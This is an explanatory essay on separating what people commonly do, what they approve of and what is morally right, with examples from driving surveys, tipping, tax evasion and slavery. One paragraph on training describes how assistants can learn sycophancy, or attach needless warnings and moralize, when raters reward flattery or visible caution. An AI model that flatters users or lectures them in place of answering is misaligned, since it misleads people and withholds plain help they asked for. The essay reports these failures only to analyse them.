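# How AI assistants should separate what people typically do from what they ought to do

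## What is common, what is approved and what is right

People often ask AI assistants whether something is normal, such as lending money to a brother or looking through a partner's phone. The question can be about what people do, what people approve of, or what a person ought to do. The answers to these are often the same. For example, most shoppers pay for their groceries, most people think shoppers should pay, and shoppers should pay. When the answers differ, an assistant has to know which one it is giving.

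Suppose a driver asks an AI assistant, "Is it normal to read a text at the wheel?" The assistant could truthfully reply that 38% of American drivers admitted in 2025 to having done it in the past month (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026, *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*), or that 94% of drivers believe the people who matter to them would disapprove. It could also say that reading a text while driving is wrong because it risks other people's lives for a message that can nearly always wait. These answers are compatible, but a driver who hears only the first may come away with a very different idea of what is acceptable than one who hears all three.

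### The notions and their neighbors

Common practice, which psychologists call the descriptive norm, is what most members of a named group do. An act's prevalence is the share of the group that does it, which can be high without reaching a majority. Social approval, or the injunctive norm, is what most members of a named group approve or disapprove of. A moral requirement is what a person morally ought to do, whether or not others do it or approve of it.

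The psychologists' distinction between what people do and what they approve of goes back to *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990). Critics at the time thought norms were too vague a concept to explain behavior, and the three psychologists replied that researchers had been using one word for two things. People treat what others do as information about what is sensible ("If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do"), while others' approval influences them through the prospect of reward or punishment. The psychologists wrote that the two are easy to confuse because people usually do what people approve of.

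Their first experiment put the two at odds in a hospital parking garage. The researchers tucked a handbill under the windshield wiper of every car and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. Every two hours they switched the floor between heavily littered and clean. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same either way, yet 41% of drivers dropped the handbill in the littered garage and 11% in the clean one. When a stranger drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the driver, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. The theory's finer predictions have weaker support. Cialdini and colleagues expected a single piece of litter on clean ground to reduce littering by drawing attention to how clean the rest was, but in their second experiment the drop (from 18% to 10%) was too small to rule out chance. A 2021 replication described in FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching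 text, again found that the state of the ground mattered, but also that one piece of litter could be enough to start people littering. The broad result matters most here, which is that evidence about what others do can shift behavior even where nearly everyone disapproves of it.

People act on beliefs about norms, and those beliefs can be wrong. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) distinguishes two kinds of belief. An empirical expectation is the belief that a large enough part of the relevant group behaves a certain way. A normative expectation is the belief that a large enough part of the group thinks one ought to behave that way and may punish those who don't. What counts as large enough varies from person to person. On this account, a social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they hold both expectations,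 while a convention, such as bowing or shaking hands when meeting a stranger, needs only the empirical one. A person who asks an assistant whether something is normal is often unsure about one of these expectations, and the answer will help shape it.

Bicchieri distinguishes moral norms from social norms because people's allegiance to moral norms does not depend on what others do. It is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues that nobody else pays, but few would excuse a soldier for murdering prisoners because his comrades did the same. Bicchieri concedes that the line between social and moral norms is debatable. The account also only describes how people hold moral norms, and they can hold a mistaken one just as unconditionally. A moral requirement is therefore different from a moral norm that a community happens to have.

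The same chapter describes a case where practice and approval agree and both are wrong. In some communities, a family is expected to kill a daughter or sister whose conduct has dishonored it, and a family that refuses faces ridicule and ostracism. An assistant asked about such a place could correctly report that the killing is customary and that neighbors demand it, but the killing would still be murder.

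Law, prudence and personal conviction are also easily confused with what is common, approved or right. Law is the set of explicit rules that a state makes and enforces. A legislature can ban overnight what most people do, or leave a cruel act legal. Prudence concerns what serves the person asking, so "you might crash" and "you might get a fine" are prudential answers. Personal conviction is what an individual believes people ought to do. Bicchieri predicts that when people's convictions conflict with what they think the group expects, they will usually follow the group, which is one reason why behavior is poor evidence of what a person thinks is right.

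### The driving figures

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity funded largely by American motoring clubs, has run its survey of drivers 18 times. For the latest edition, Zhang and Steinbach analyzed answers from 2,699 licensed drivers, collected in July and August 2025 and weighted to match the US population aged 16 and over. Drivers reported what they had done and how they thought others would judge it, so we can compare the two.

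| Behavior at the wheel | Did it at least once in the past 30 days | Believe people important to them would disapprove | Call it very or extremely dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a text or email | 38% | 94% | 91% |
| Typing or sending one | 28% | 94% | 93% |
| Holding a phone and talking | 32% | 85% | 69% |
| Scrolling through social media | 10% | 98% | 95% |
| Driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 48% | 83% | 48% |
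| Driving when too tired to keep one's eyes open easily | 20% | 98% | 95% |

The groups in the second and third columns must overlap. If 38% of drivers read a text and 94% expected disapproval, at least 32% were in both groups, which is more than four in five of those who read one. Ignorance of what their friends and family would think therefore can't explain why most of these drivers read a text.

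The disapproval question is about "people who are important to you", so it measures something close to Bicchieri's normative expectation rather than the driver's own judgment. An earlier edition did ask drivers for their own judgment. Claims Journal (2015) reported that 44% of drivers admitted to speeding on residential streets in the previous month, while 65% called it completely unacceptable. By the same arithmetic, at least 9% had recently done something they considered completely unacceptable.

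None of the columns contains the moral answer, which depends on what reading a text at the wheel does to people. Zhang and Steinbach cite a federal count of 3,275 deaths in distraction-affected crashes in 2023, though phones are only one of the distractions. The danger to a cyclist would be the same if 80% of drivers read texts at the wheel and their friends did not object. A count of drivers cannot by itself settle what a driver ought to do, a point philosophers discuss as the is-ought gap. The survey also reports that 83% of drivers would support a ban on holding and talking on a phone, and 40% a ban on reading or sending messages even with hands-free technology, but support for a law is a form of approval and does not show what a given state's code contains.

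### Common among whom?

By the definition above, reading a text while driving is not common practice among American drivers, since 62% said they had not done it in the past month. It is still widespread, though the rate varies greatly by age. Among drivers aged 25 to 39, 49% said they had done it, close enough to half that sampling error could put the true share on either side. Among those aged 75 and over, 14% said they had. An assistant that tells a retired driver "about half of drivers do this" is giving a figure that is roughly right for drivers aged 25 to 39. The sample covers only the United States, so it cannot be used to tell a driver in Lagos or Oslo how common the practice is there.

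How a survey measures a behavior matters as much as which group it covers. Only about 5% of drivers said they read messages at the wheel regularly or fairly often, so "38% do it" and "5% do it" can both be fair summaries of the same survey. The easiest number to misuse is 88%, the share of drivers who think others in their neighborhood use a phone while driving at least sometimes. It measures how many people have noticed the behavior or assume it happens, and a neighborhood with a handful of offenders could produce the same figure.

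Zhang and Steinbach acknowledge that some drivers will have kept quiet about conduct they know looks bad, so the self-reported figure of 38% is more likely too low than too high. They also found that drivers who perceived more risky driving around them were more likely to read messages at the wheel themselves, with an odds ratio of 1.24. These drivers may be following the example of others, or people who read messages at the wheel may like to think everyone does. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

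### When people misjudge what others approve of

A claim about approval also needs to name the group that approves. Approval is harder to observe than behavior, because people can see what others do but have to guess what they think, and a whole group can guess wrong. The psychologist Floyd Allport introduced the idea of pluralistic ignorance about a century ago, which *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes as a situation in which group members systematically misestimate their peers' attitudes, feelings and private behavior.

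In the best-known example, from 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with the drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Students on the whole rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. Their own ratings should have averaged out to the average student's comfort, so they were overestimating how comfortable the others were. If asked whether students approved of the drinking, they would have sincerely but mistakenly said yes.

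Bicchieri explains how such a mistake sustains itself. People who dislike a norm see others comply and assume that those others, unlike themselves, are acting on their real preferences. Fearing ridicule, they hide their dislike and comply too, which gives observers more false evidence that people endorse the norm. A norm that hardly anyone likes can last a long time this way. Publishing the true figures may not end it, because people must also believe that others will change and that nobody will punish them for stopping. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) saw signs of the same social pressure in research on student drinking, where behavior grew more uniform and closer to the perceived norm over time. The error also occurs outside campuses. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports that Americans put that support at little more than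 half its real level.

The 94% in the driving survey seems unlikely to be an error of this kind for reading texts, since 91% of drivers themselves call the act very or extremely dangerous. Freeway speeding is less clear, because 83% expect disapproval but only 48% see serious danger, and 48% had done it in the past month. Drivers may be overestimating how much their friends mind, though people can also disapprove of speeding for reasons other than danger. In that case, a careful assistant would report what drivers think others would say and label it as such.

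### How an assistant comes to answer as it does

Developers build an assistant in two stages. They first train a neural network, a very large adjustable mathematical function, to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right continuation a little more probable. The resulting language model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not consistently answer questions. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model to do so using examples of good replies. They then have people or other models score its replies, and adjust it to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

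Both stages of training can affect how a model answers the driver's question. The text that the model learns to predict mixes estimates of what people do with excuses and moral judgments, usually without labels. "Everyone does it" may be an estimate in one comment and a plea for leniency in the next. The text also records what people were willing to write, which under pluralistic ignorance can differ from what they think. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* argues that, for this reason, robots that learn norms by asking people about them may end up following norms that many in the community want abandoned. The same problem seems to apply to learning from written text. In post-training, the model may learn sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice) if raters prefer replies that make the user feel better, or it may learn to attach a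 warning to everything if the scoring rewards visible caution.

An assistant can fail a driver by treating what is common as acceptable, suggesting that reading a text at the wheel is fine when the only support it gives is that many drivers do it. It can also fail by moralizing, as when someone asks how many drivers read texts and gets a lecture on road safety instead of the number.

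## When common practice is evidence about what is right

Anyone who treats what is common as acceptable relies on a short argument, usually without spelling it out:

1. Most members of the group do X.
2. So it is permissible for a member of the group to do X.

The argument is invalid as it stands, because the premise could be true and the conclusion false. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he noticed that moral writers would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start telling readers how things ought to be. A conclusion about what people ought to do, or may do, needs at least one premise about what they ought to do or may do. The gap between descriptive premises and such a conclusion is called the is-ought gap, and the extra premise is called a bridge premise.

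The simplest bridge premise is that whatever most members of a group do is permissible. It makes the argument valid, but hardly anyone could accept it on reflection, because an act that was wrong when 49% of people did it would become permissible once a few more joined in.

*When Are Norms Prescriptive?* (Scharding and Warren, 2023) argues that business ethics researchers often skip the bridge premise, labeling a behavior "ethical" when they have shown only that it is widespread or popular. According to the paper, whether something is ethical does not depend on how many people do it or approve of it. That is correct as a point of logic, but logically independent facts can still tend to occur together, as smoke and fire do, so common practice might still be evidence about what is right.

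Some philosophers think the gap between is and ought is less clear than Hume made it look. They point to what Bernard Williams called thick ethical concepts, such as cruelty, which describe and evaluate at once. Anyone who calls a killing cruel describes it and also implies that nobody should do it. Scharding and Warren are unpersuaded. Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't support the argument from common practice, because "Most drivers do it" is a count with no evaluation built in. "It's normal" is more ambiguous, since people use "normal" both for what is frequent and for what is fine, and experiments find that they readily shift from one meaning to the other.

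Four narrower premises linking what is common to what is right are more plausible. A practice may solve a coordination problem, or reflect experience that no individual has. It may be unfair to demand restraint of one person when others do not comply. And when a wrong act is widespread, each person who does it may deserve less blame. These premises can be tested against driving on the right, tipping, tax evasion and historical slavery. Slavery is a good test because almost everyone is surer that it was wrong than they are of any theory. In some places where slavery existed, though, it was not common practice in the strict sense. Most free families in the American South owned no slaves, but the law protected those who did and most of their neighbors accepted it.

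### Practices that settle a coordination problem

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analyzed conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which people want to fit in with what others do and more than one way of fitting in would work. Nearly everyone prefers to follow a convention as long as the others do, and would have been content to follow a different one if the others had.

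Driving on the right is the standard example. Suppose a share *q* of oncoming drivers keep to their right. A driver who also keeps right is on a collision course with the remaining 1 − *q*, while one who keeps left is on a collision course with *q*. Keeping right is therefore safer whenever *q* is above one half, and far safer when *q* is close to one. Together with the moral premise that people should not needlessly endanger others, this implies that a driver in the United States is obligated, not just permitted, to keep right. The same premise requires keeping left in Britain. Practice makes a moral difference here only because it determines which act is dangerous, and the duty not to endanger people exists independently of it.

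Tipping is not a coordination problem in Lewis's sense, because a diner would save money by leaving nothing no matter what other diners did. But practice does settle how much a diner should leave. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) observes that people in tipping cultures learn what is appropriate from the kind of restaurant, the quality of the service and the location, and would struggle to state the rule. A diner who leaves nothing wrongs no one where nobody tips, but where employers set wages on the assumption that customers will tip, that diner takes advantage of an arrangement the server was counting on.

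Tax evasion does not solve a coordination problem, because evaders are not trying to match what others do. They do best when everyone else pays.

Slaveholders did coordinate with one another, for example on prices and on returning people who escaped. But Lewis's conditions fail once the enslaved are counted among the people involved, because they did not prefer to conform and would have welcomed almost any alternative. Slavery plausibly counts as a convention only if the group is limited to those who benefited from it.

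### Practices that store experience

Defenders of tradition such as Edmund Burke have argued that an old practice may contain more knowledge than any one person who follows it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, cite an example from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. A 2021 study found that expert Hadza bow makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most justified their choices with comments such as "it is the Hadza way". Yet their bows work well enough to supply most of the meat in the Hadza diet. An apprentice who skipped every step that nobody could explain would probably make a worse bow.

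A hunter with a bad bow may go without a meal, which gives hunters a reason to notice and drop mistakes. Many practices lack this kind of feedback. Leibo and colleagues mention taboos on harmless foods, and they stress that norms can arise without being fair or efficient. People who follow a set of rules can also find it hard to tell which ones are useful. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing … quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that people punish breaches of important rules and of "silly" ones in much the same way, so the punishment doesn't reveal which rules matter. This should make people slower to discard a practice they can't explain, and slower to assume it has a purpose.

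A long habit of driving on the right is no evidence that right is better than left, since both work. Tipping may persist because people have learned that it helps reward service a restaurant owner can't see, or because nobody wants to look mean. Long-standing tax evasion mostly shows which taxes the state fails to collect. It could also be a sign that officials steal the money, which would bear on whether people should pay, but the reason against paying would then be the theft, and the evasion would only be evidence of it.

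Slavery lasted for thousands of years in many societies, which shows that a practice can survive because it suits the people with the power to maintain it, even if it is wrong. The enslaved suffered most of the harm and had little power to end it, so the worst harms did not lead to correction. Experience is a better guide where the people harmed by a practice can change it or leave. Leibo and colleagues, drawing partly on the economist Friedrich Hayek, describe favorable conditions of this kind, in which small communities, protected from one another, try out different norms and the successful norms spread by voluntary adoption.

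### Restraint when others do not comply

It may be unfair to expect one person to hold back while everyone else goes ahead. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that people need not act on the laws of nature, such as keeping agreements, when nobody else does and obeying would ruin them. The exemption ends once they have enough security that others will obey too. The philosopher Kurt Baier gave a different reason. If the only point of refraining is to prevent a bad result that others will bring about anyway, the sacrifice achieves nothing. Baier made an exception where the group's morality, custom or law already forbids the behavior.

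*When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* (1991), by the ethicist Ronald Green, is mainly about managers whose competitors cut corners. Green proposes five conditions for deciding when the fact that many people do something justifies doing it. One concerns unavoidable harm to the person who refrains, such as going out of business, and another concerns serious harm to other people. Green also asks what would follow if everyone knew that the behavior was allowed, particularly whether this would encourage others to do worse. Preferring the easier option doesn't count as unavoidable harm, because the alternatives have to be weighed reasonably and impartially. On this account, the number of people doing something matters when it makes refraining ruinous or pointless.

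Richard De George replied the same year, in *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, that people do not usually accept that the excuse justifies an otherwise immoral act. Children try it on their parents without success, and businesspeople try it when they pay bribes abroad. De George adds that Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if it contained ten just men, and never suggested that anyone there was just for doing what the rest did. This reply refutes the claim that common practice alone justifies an act, but it is less effective against Green's conditions, which require more than common practice.

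The fairness premise has the most force when applied to tax evasion. If a builder's competitors all hide half their income and undercut every honest bid, and paying in full would close the builder's firm, then requiring the builder to pay is much harsher than it would be in a country where others paid. An employee with some undeclared weekend earnings can't make the same argument, because paying would only be a nuisance. Paying also isn't pointless, since each payment still funds something. Baier's exception for illegal conduct would count against both the builder and the employee.

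People who say that everyone cheats should also check whether it is true. Scharding and Warren describe an experiment in which some British taxpayers who had not paid on time received letters saying that nine out of ten people pay on time, while others received letters saying that nine out of ten agree everyone should. Late payment is different from evasion, but the letters show that it is possible to report common practice or social approval without giving a reason why paying tax is right.

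The fairness premise adds nothing to the case for driving on the right, because a driver who kept right after everyone else had switched to the left would be endangering people, not showing restraint. It also adds little to the case for tipping, because a tip still reaches the server when other customers leave nothing, and the server then needs it more.

A Virginia slaveholder who freed the people he held would have taken a loss that his neighbors avoided, and slavery would have continued. He still had no right to keep them. He owed each of them freedom, and they had no part in his neighbors' refusal to do the same. The fairness premise works best for shared burdens, where the complaint is about how people divide them, and fails when the act wrongs a particular person.

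### Wide practice as an excuse

Green distinguishes justification from excuse. An act is justified if the person who performs it deserves no blame or punishment. It is excusable if people still consider it impermissible but would withhold blame because of something like incapacity or ignorance. Common practice can provide an excuse, because people who have seen everyone do something may never have had reason to question it, and those who did may have faced pressure to go along.

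A visitor from a country without tipping who leaves no tip in Chicago has a good excuse. So does an American in London who drifts to the right side of the road out of habit, though the excuse doesn't reduce the danger to oncoming traffic. Someone who evades tax among other evaders knows that the money is due, so they can't plead ignorance, though pressure or resentment might reduce the blame.

It is harder to say how far the excuse covers slaveholders. A person who grew up hearing from parents, clergy and courts that slavery was proper was less likely to see that it was wrong than someone raised among abolitionists. But slaveholders could see much of the evidence for themselves. Enslaved people ran away, rebelled and pleaded not to lose their children, and a slaveholder who failed to draw the obvious conclusion had a strong interest in not drawing it. Even if the excuse reduces a slaveholder's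 guilt, it does not reduce the wrong done to the enslaved.

The blame premise therefore cannot support the conclusion that X is permissible, because only wrong acts need an excuse. Telling someone who feels like a monster that "plenty of people have done this" can be kind and accurate, but it misleads them if they hear it as permission to repeat the act.

### How much the evidence is worth

Probability gives a more precise way to treat common practice as evidence. Bayes' rule says how far an observation should change the odds between two hypotheses. Here they are that an act is permissible and that it is wrong, and the observation is that the act is common:

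odds of permissible to wrong, after the observation = odds before × P(common given permissible) ÷ P(common given wrong)

The figures here are invented. Suppose someone starts with even odds that an act is permissible, and thinks an act of this type has a 0.6 chance of being common if it is permissible and a 0.3 chance if it is wrong. Learning that the act is common doubles the odds, so the probability that it is permissible rises from 0.50 to 0.67 (0.6 ÷ 0.9). Now suppose the act is tempting and rarely punished, so it would have a 0.55 chance of being common even if it were wrong. The probability then rises only to 0.52 (0.6 ÷ 1.15), because the act is almost as likely to be common if it is wrong as if it is permissible.

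Reading a text while driving is an act of this second type. The message is interesting, the police rarely notice, and most drivers who do it arrive safely. Even if the share of American drivers who admit to it rose from 38% to 60%, that would be weak evidence that it was all right. Common behavior is more informative when it goes against people's self-interest. If most people who find a wallet full of cash return it, temptation can't explain what they do, and it's more likely that they see a good reason to give it back.

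Common practice is also weaker evidence when people copy each other. A thousand people who each thought about a question separately tell us more than a thousand who followed the first one. In the parking-garage experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, drivers littered more when the floor was already dirty, so some of them littered because of the litter already there. We therefore shouldn't count each handbill they dropped as an independent judgment that littering is acceptable.

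The starting probability also matters. If other reasons have already lowered the probability that an act is permissible to 5%, the more favorable pair of figures raises it only to about 10%. The case against slavery is so strong that no number of slaveholders could come close to overturning it.

This reasoning does not derive an ought from an is, because the 0.6 and the 0.3 rest on a bridge premise, that people are at least somewhat less likely to do things that are wrong. Someone who thought people were indifferent to morality would set the two figures equal and learn nothing about whether a practice is right from how common it is.

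American negligence law treats custom in a similar way, as Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) shows. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. By noon the wind had risen to a gale, and two barges later sank off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a radio receiver, which could have picked up storm warnings in time for the tugs to seek shelter.

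The court had to decide whether the tugs' owner had been careless in leaving out equipment that many other owners also left out. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually what people commonly do, but denied that common practice is ever strictly its measure, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts must decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." The court held the tugs liable.

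Hand did not need to go that far to decide the case because, as he noted, there was no custom about radio receivers. Some tugs had them and some did not. The broader statement has lasted, and American courts were still quoting the Second Circuit's opinion in 1999 and 2000. It concerns legal liability, but the reasoning also applies to morality. An industry's habits are useful evidence about sensible precautions, because its members know the work and lose money when a barge sinks. But they can also all leave out the same piece of safety equipment to save money.

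### Moral rules and conventional rules

Whether someone should drive on the right depends on what other drivers do, but slavery is wrong regardless of how many people practice it. Research that the psychologist Elliot Turiel began in the 1970s suggests that even small children notice this kind of difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, Turiel was arguing against Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that young children see all rules as whatever adults enforce.

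In a typical study, a researcher tells a child about another child who breaks a rule, such as by pushing someone off a swing or wearing pajamas to school. The researcher asks whether the act is wrong, and then whether it would still be wrong if the principal allowed it or if it happened at a school in another country with no rule against it. The child then explains why it is wrong. Turiel classed a judgment as moral if the child said the act would be wrong no matter who allowed it or where it happened, and as conventional if its wrongness depended on the local rule.

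By their fourth birthday, most children judged hitting and stealing to be wrong whatever the teacher said, usually because someone got hurt. But they thought chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name was wrong only while a rule forbade it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result an overwhelming victory over Piaget and Kohlberg.

The dispute is mostly about Turiel's further claim that moral rules are always about harm, justice or rights. The anthropologist Richard Shweder objected that people outside the West treat much more than that as moral. In 1993 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues tested the claim with stories about offensive acts, which they meant to be harmless, such as a man having sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. They asked people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife, whether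 someone should stop or punish the person. They also described one country where people often do the act and another where they never do, and asked whether both customs were acceptable. People in Recife, the poorest and least westernized of the three cities, were more likely than Philadelphians to treat the acts as moral violations. Social class made a bigger difference, and poorer people moralized more in every city.

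Turiel's colleagues object to the punishment question because people also punish breaches of convention. Two later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues (2016 and 2020) used questions closer to Turiel's and still found that people treated many acts as moral violations while saying nobody was harmed. Studies of disgust have been less clear. Shaun Nichols found that people think it wrong to spit in one's own water glass at a dinner party even if the host allows it, and concluded that strong feeling, rather than harm, makes a rule seem more than conventional. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the study and asked about harm, 71% of participants said the act negatively affected the other guests.

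Leibo and colleagues (2025) think cross-cultural data have effectively rebutted Turiel's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, describing the question as unsettled and many of the earlier studies as having serious methodological flaws. That caution seems right, because the considerable evidence against a purely harm-based morality does not refute the simpler finding that people treat some rules as depending on local authority and others as holding regardless of it.

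That finding describes how people think and does not show which of their judgments are true. The philosopher William Frankena distinguished two meanings of "moral", one opposed to "non-moral" and the other to "immoral". Turiel's questions concern only the first. A judgment can be moral in this sense and still be mistaken, as can the moral norms that Bicchieri describes.

Turiel's questions are still useful for checking an argument from common practice. If everyone stopped doing something, or the authorities allowed the opposite, would the reason for or against it disappear? The reason for tipping largely would, but the reason against slavery would remain. Morality and convention can also overlap, as they do in the rule to drive on the right. The choice of side is conventional, but once people have made it, driving on the other side puts lives at risk.

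### The theory of appropriateness

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, doubt that there is much to gain from looking for a morality behind people's norms. The 2026 version of their theory starts from the claim that people mostly choose what to do by asking themselves what someone like them does in a similar situation. In this account, people answer by continuing a familiar pattern, much as a language model continues a text.

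Leibo and colleagues (2024) define a convention as a pattern of behavior that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. They make this precise with a thought experiment. Let *m* be a person's memories and *a* a familiar act, such as answering the phone with "hello". Now edit the memories so that everyone in them says "duck duck duck" instead, and call the new act *a′* and the edited memories *m′*. The person is sensitive to convention if two things hold:

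- *p*(*a* given *m′*) < *p*(*a* given *m*), so "hello" has become less likely than it was
- *p*(*a* given *m′*) < *p*(*a′* given *m′*), so "hello" is now less likely than "duck duck duck"

A sanction is any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval, including gossip that the target never hears. A behavior is normative when a society-wide, conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative.

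These definitions distinguish practice from approval. People can share a convention that nobody enforces, such as a standard thread for nuts and bolts. Approval can also conflict with the law. On a road with a 65 mph limit where everyone expects 75, other drivers may honk at someone who obeys the limit. The theory also gives a reason why bad norms last, besides the fear of ridicule that Bicchieri describes. People learn what to condemn by watching what others condemn, each condemnation adds to the precedent, and nobody can change the pattern alone. A slave society could persist this way.

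Leibo and colleagues do not claim that such a society was therefore right. They say that "appropriate" does not map neatly onto "morally good", and give slavery as an example of something people once considered appropriate and now find abhorrent. They also leave open whether universal moral truths exist, suggesting that some norms, such as those that limit harm, might be necessary for any society to last.

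Leibo and colleagues' best argument is that people find it hard to see past their own upbringing. People feel breaches of local custom as strongly as breaches of rules that nearly every culture shares, and can't easily tell the two apart. Someone who claims to be reporting what morality requires may therefore be reporting what their own circle approves of. AI assistants clearly carry this risk, because a few companies build them and people all over the world consult them. Leibo and colleagues would rather have many assistants suited to different communities than one that applies a single standard everywhere.

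The theory proposed by Leibo and colleagues has difficulty with a practice that is common, approved and wrong. They hold that calling something moral asserts that the community approves of it, and that people say so to influence what others do. Taken literally, this would mean that an early abolitionist who called slavery wrong in a society that approved of it was simply mistaken about the community. Leibo and colleagues could answer that the abolitionist was trying to change the norm, and their theory does explain how such attempts succeed. But the abolitionist was also pointing to what slavery did to the enslaved, and that was just as good a reason before anyone was persuaded.

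The same problem affects their treatment of atrocities. In the 2025 paper they deny that "anything goes", but they describe the condemnation of war crimes as a principle that particular political systems defend for practical purposes rather than as a timeless value. This view gives people who already want to live together peacefully a reason to uphold the condemnation. It offers less to the victims of a regime that is stable, popular at home and indifferent to outside opinion.

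A visitor deciding how much to tip in Chicago needs to know little more than what people there expect and how they treat someone who doesn't comply. A Virginian in 1850 deciding whether to help catch someone who had escaped slavery could have known the same things about his neighbors. To see that he should refuse, he would also have had to consider what would happen to the person if caught.

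## How a statement about frequency comes to sound like permission

A driver who learns that 38% of American drivers read texts at the wheel has learned nothing about whether it is safe or right, but may still feel better about doing it. People mostly do what they approve of, so the driver may infer from a high number that others don't mind, and that perhaps there is nothing wrong with it. Context can also make a number sound like an endorsement. Someone who asks whether it is all right to read a partner's messages, and hears only what share of people have done it, will reasonably take the figure as an answer.

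### What people infer from a percentage

Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, ran six online studies with 2,671 participants to find out what people conclude from such figures. The first was a pilot, and the other five measured beliefs before and after participants saw a figure. Participants read short scenes about behavior such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a coworker's lunch or wearing socks with sandals. On 100-point scales, they rated whether most people would approve of the behavior, how moral others would think it, how moral they thought it themselves and how likely they would be to do it. After some trivia questions, they read the same scenes again and repeated their ratings. This time, some were told that 20% of the people in the scene were doing it, and others that 80% were.

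The table pools the five studies and shows how far, in standard deviations, the ratings moved for behaviors that people tend to see as bad. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| What participants rated | Change after hearing "80%" | Change after hearing "20%" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people would approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (may be chance) |
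| How moral they think it is themselves | +0.01 (may be chance) | −0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

When participants heard that a behavior was common, they readily inferred that people approved of it, but they were hardly more inclined to judge it right themselves. Hearing 80% instead of 20% shifted their beliefs about approval by 24 to 30 points on the original scales, depending on the study, and their own moral judgments by 1 to 6 points.

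Telling participants that a behavior was common changed their beliefs about approval much more than telling them it was uncommon. Surprise probably explains some of this. Few people expect four in five of their colleagues to steal lunches, so 80% was more surprising than 20%. Participants who already thought a behavior was common changed their beliefs less when they heard 80%.

The effect on beliefs about approval was about 3 points smaller for harmful acts than for unfair acts, and about 6 points smaller than for breaches of convention. This fits only loosely with Bicchieri's view that people hold moral norms regardless of what others do, because most of the effect remained. Participants who heard that most people in an office stole lunches still became much more willing to believe that people approved of it. They did not become more lenient themselves, and rated harmful acts as slightly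 less moral after hearing either figure.

The near-zero result for people's own judgments may understate the effect, because participants answered the same question twice in one sitting, and anyone who disliked the thought of being easily led could repeat the first answer. Even if the result is right, it is not entirely reassuring, because participants expected the numbers to change other people's moral judgments far more than they changed their own. A frequency claim could therefore start pluralistic ignorance by persuading each person that the others approve, while leaving everyone's private opinion unchanged.

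In other experiments, by Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015), participants did change their own moral judgments in response to information about frequency. They also strongly associated the concepts "common" and "moral" in a test of automatic associations, and mixed up the two kinds of information when recalling it. Scharding and Warren describe a similar experiment that used meaningless names, "phooshing" and "quining", for invented activities. Participants who heard that these activities were common inferred that they were morally appropriate.

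The difference may depend on what else people know about the behavior. People can judge stealing a coworker's lunch without knowing how common it is, but a percentage is all they know about phooshing. *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* is consistent with this. Its participants found behaviors more acceptable when more individuals performed them, but the effect was statistically clear only for behaviors that were neither good nor bad to begin with. This is a problem for AI assistants because people are more likely to ask whether something is normal when they can't already tell whether it is wrong.

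### The "common is moral" heuristic

Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) named the tendency in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*. The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to treat how common a behavior is as a sign of its moral status. They reported nine experiments in support of it.

*Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), Karolinska Institutet's account of research done there, describes an experiment in which participants watched other people play a public goods game. Each player received some money and decided how much to keep and how much to invest for the group's benefit. After every round, participants judged whether the players' choices were morally right and whether the players should lose money for them. They judged keeping the money more leniently when most players did it, and how common it was also affected whether they would spend their own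 money to punish it. Andreas Olsson, who led the research, said the growing tolerance of selfishness was a surprise.

Some of that tolerance may be reasonable. A player who keeps the money while everyone else invests benefits from their contributions, but if nobody else invests, keeping it only avoids being exploited. *Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas* (2010) likewise found that people's judgments of a free rider depend strongly on what others contribute. This resembles the fairness argument that Green tried to make precise. But fairness can't easily explain the other half of the result, that participants also judged generous choices more moral when they were common. A player who gives when nobody else does would seem to deserve more credit.

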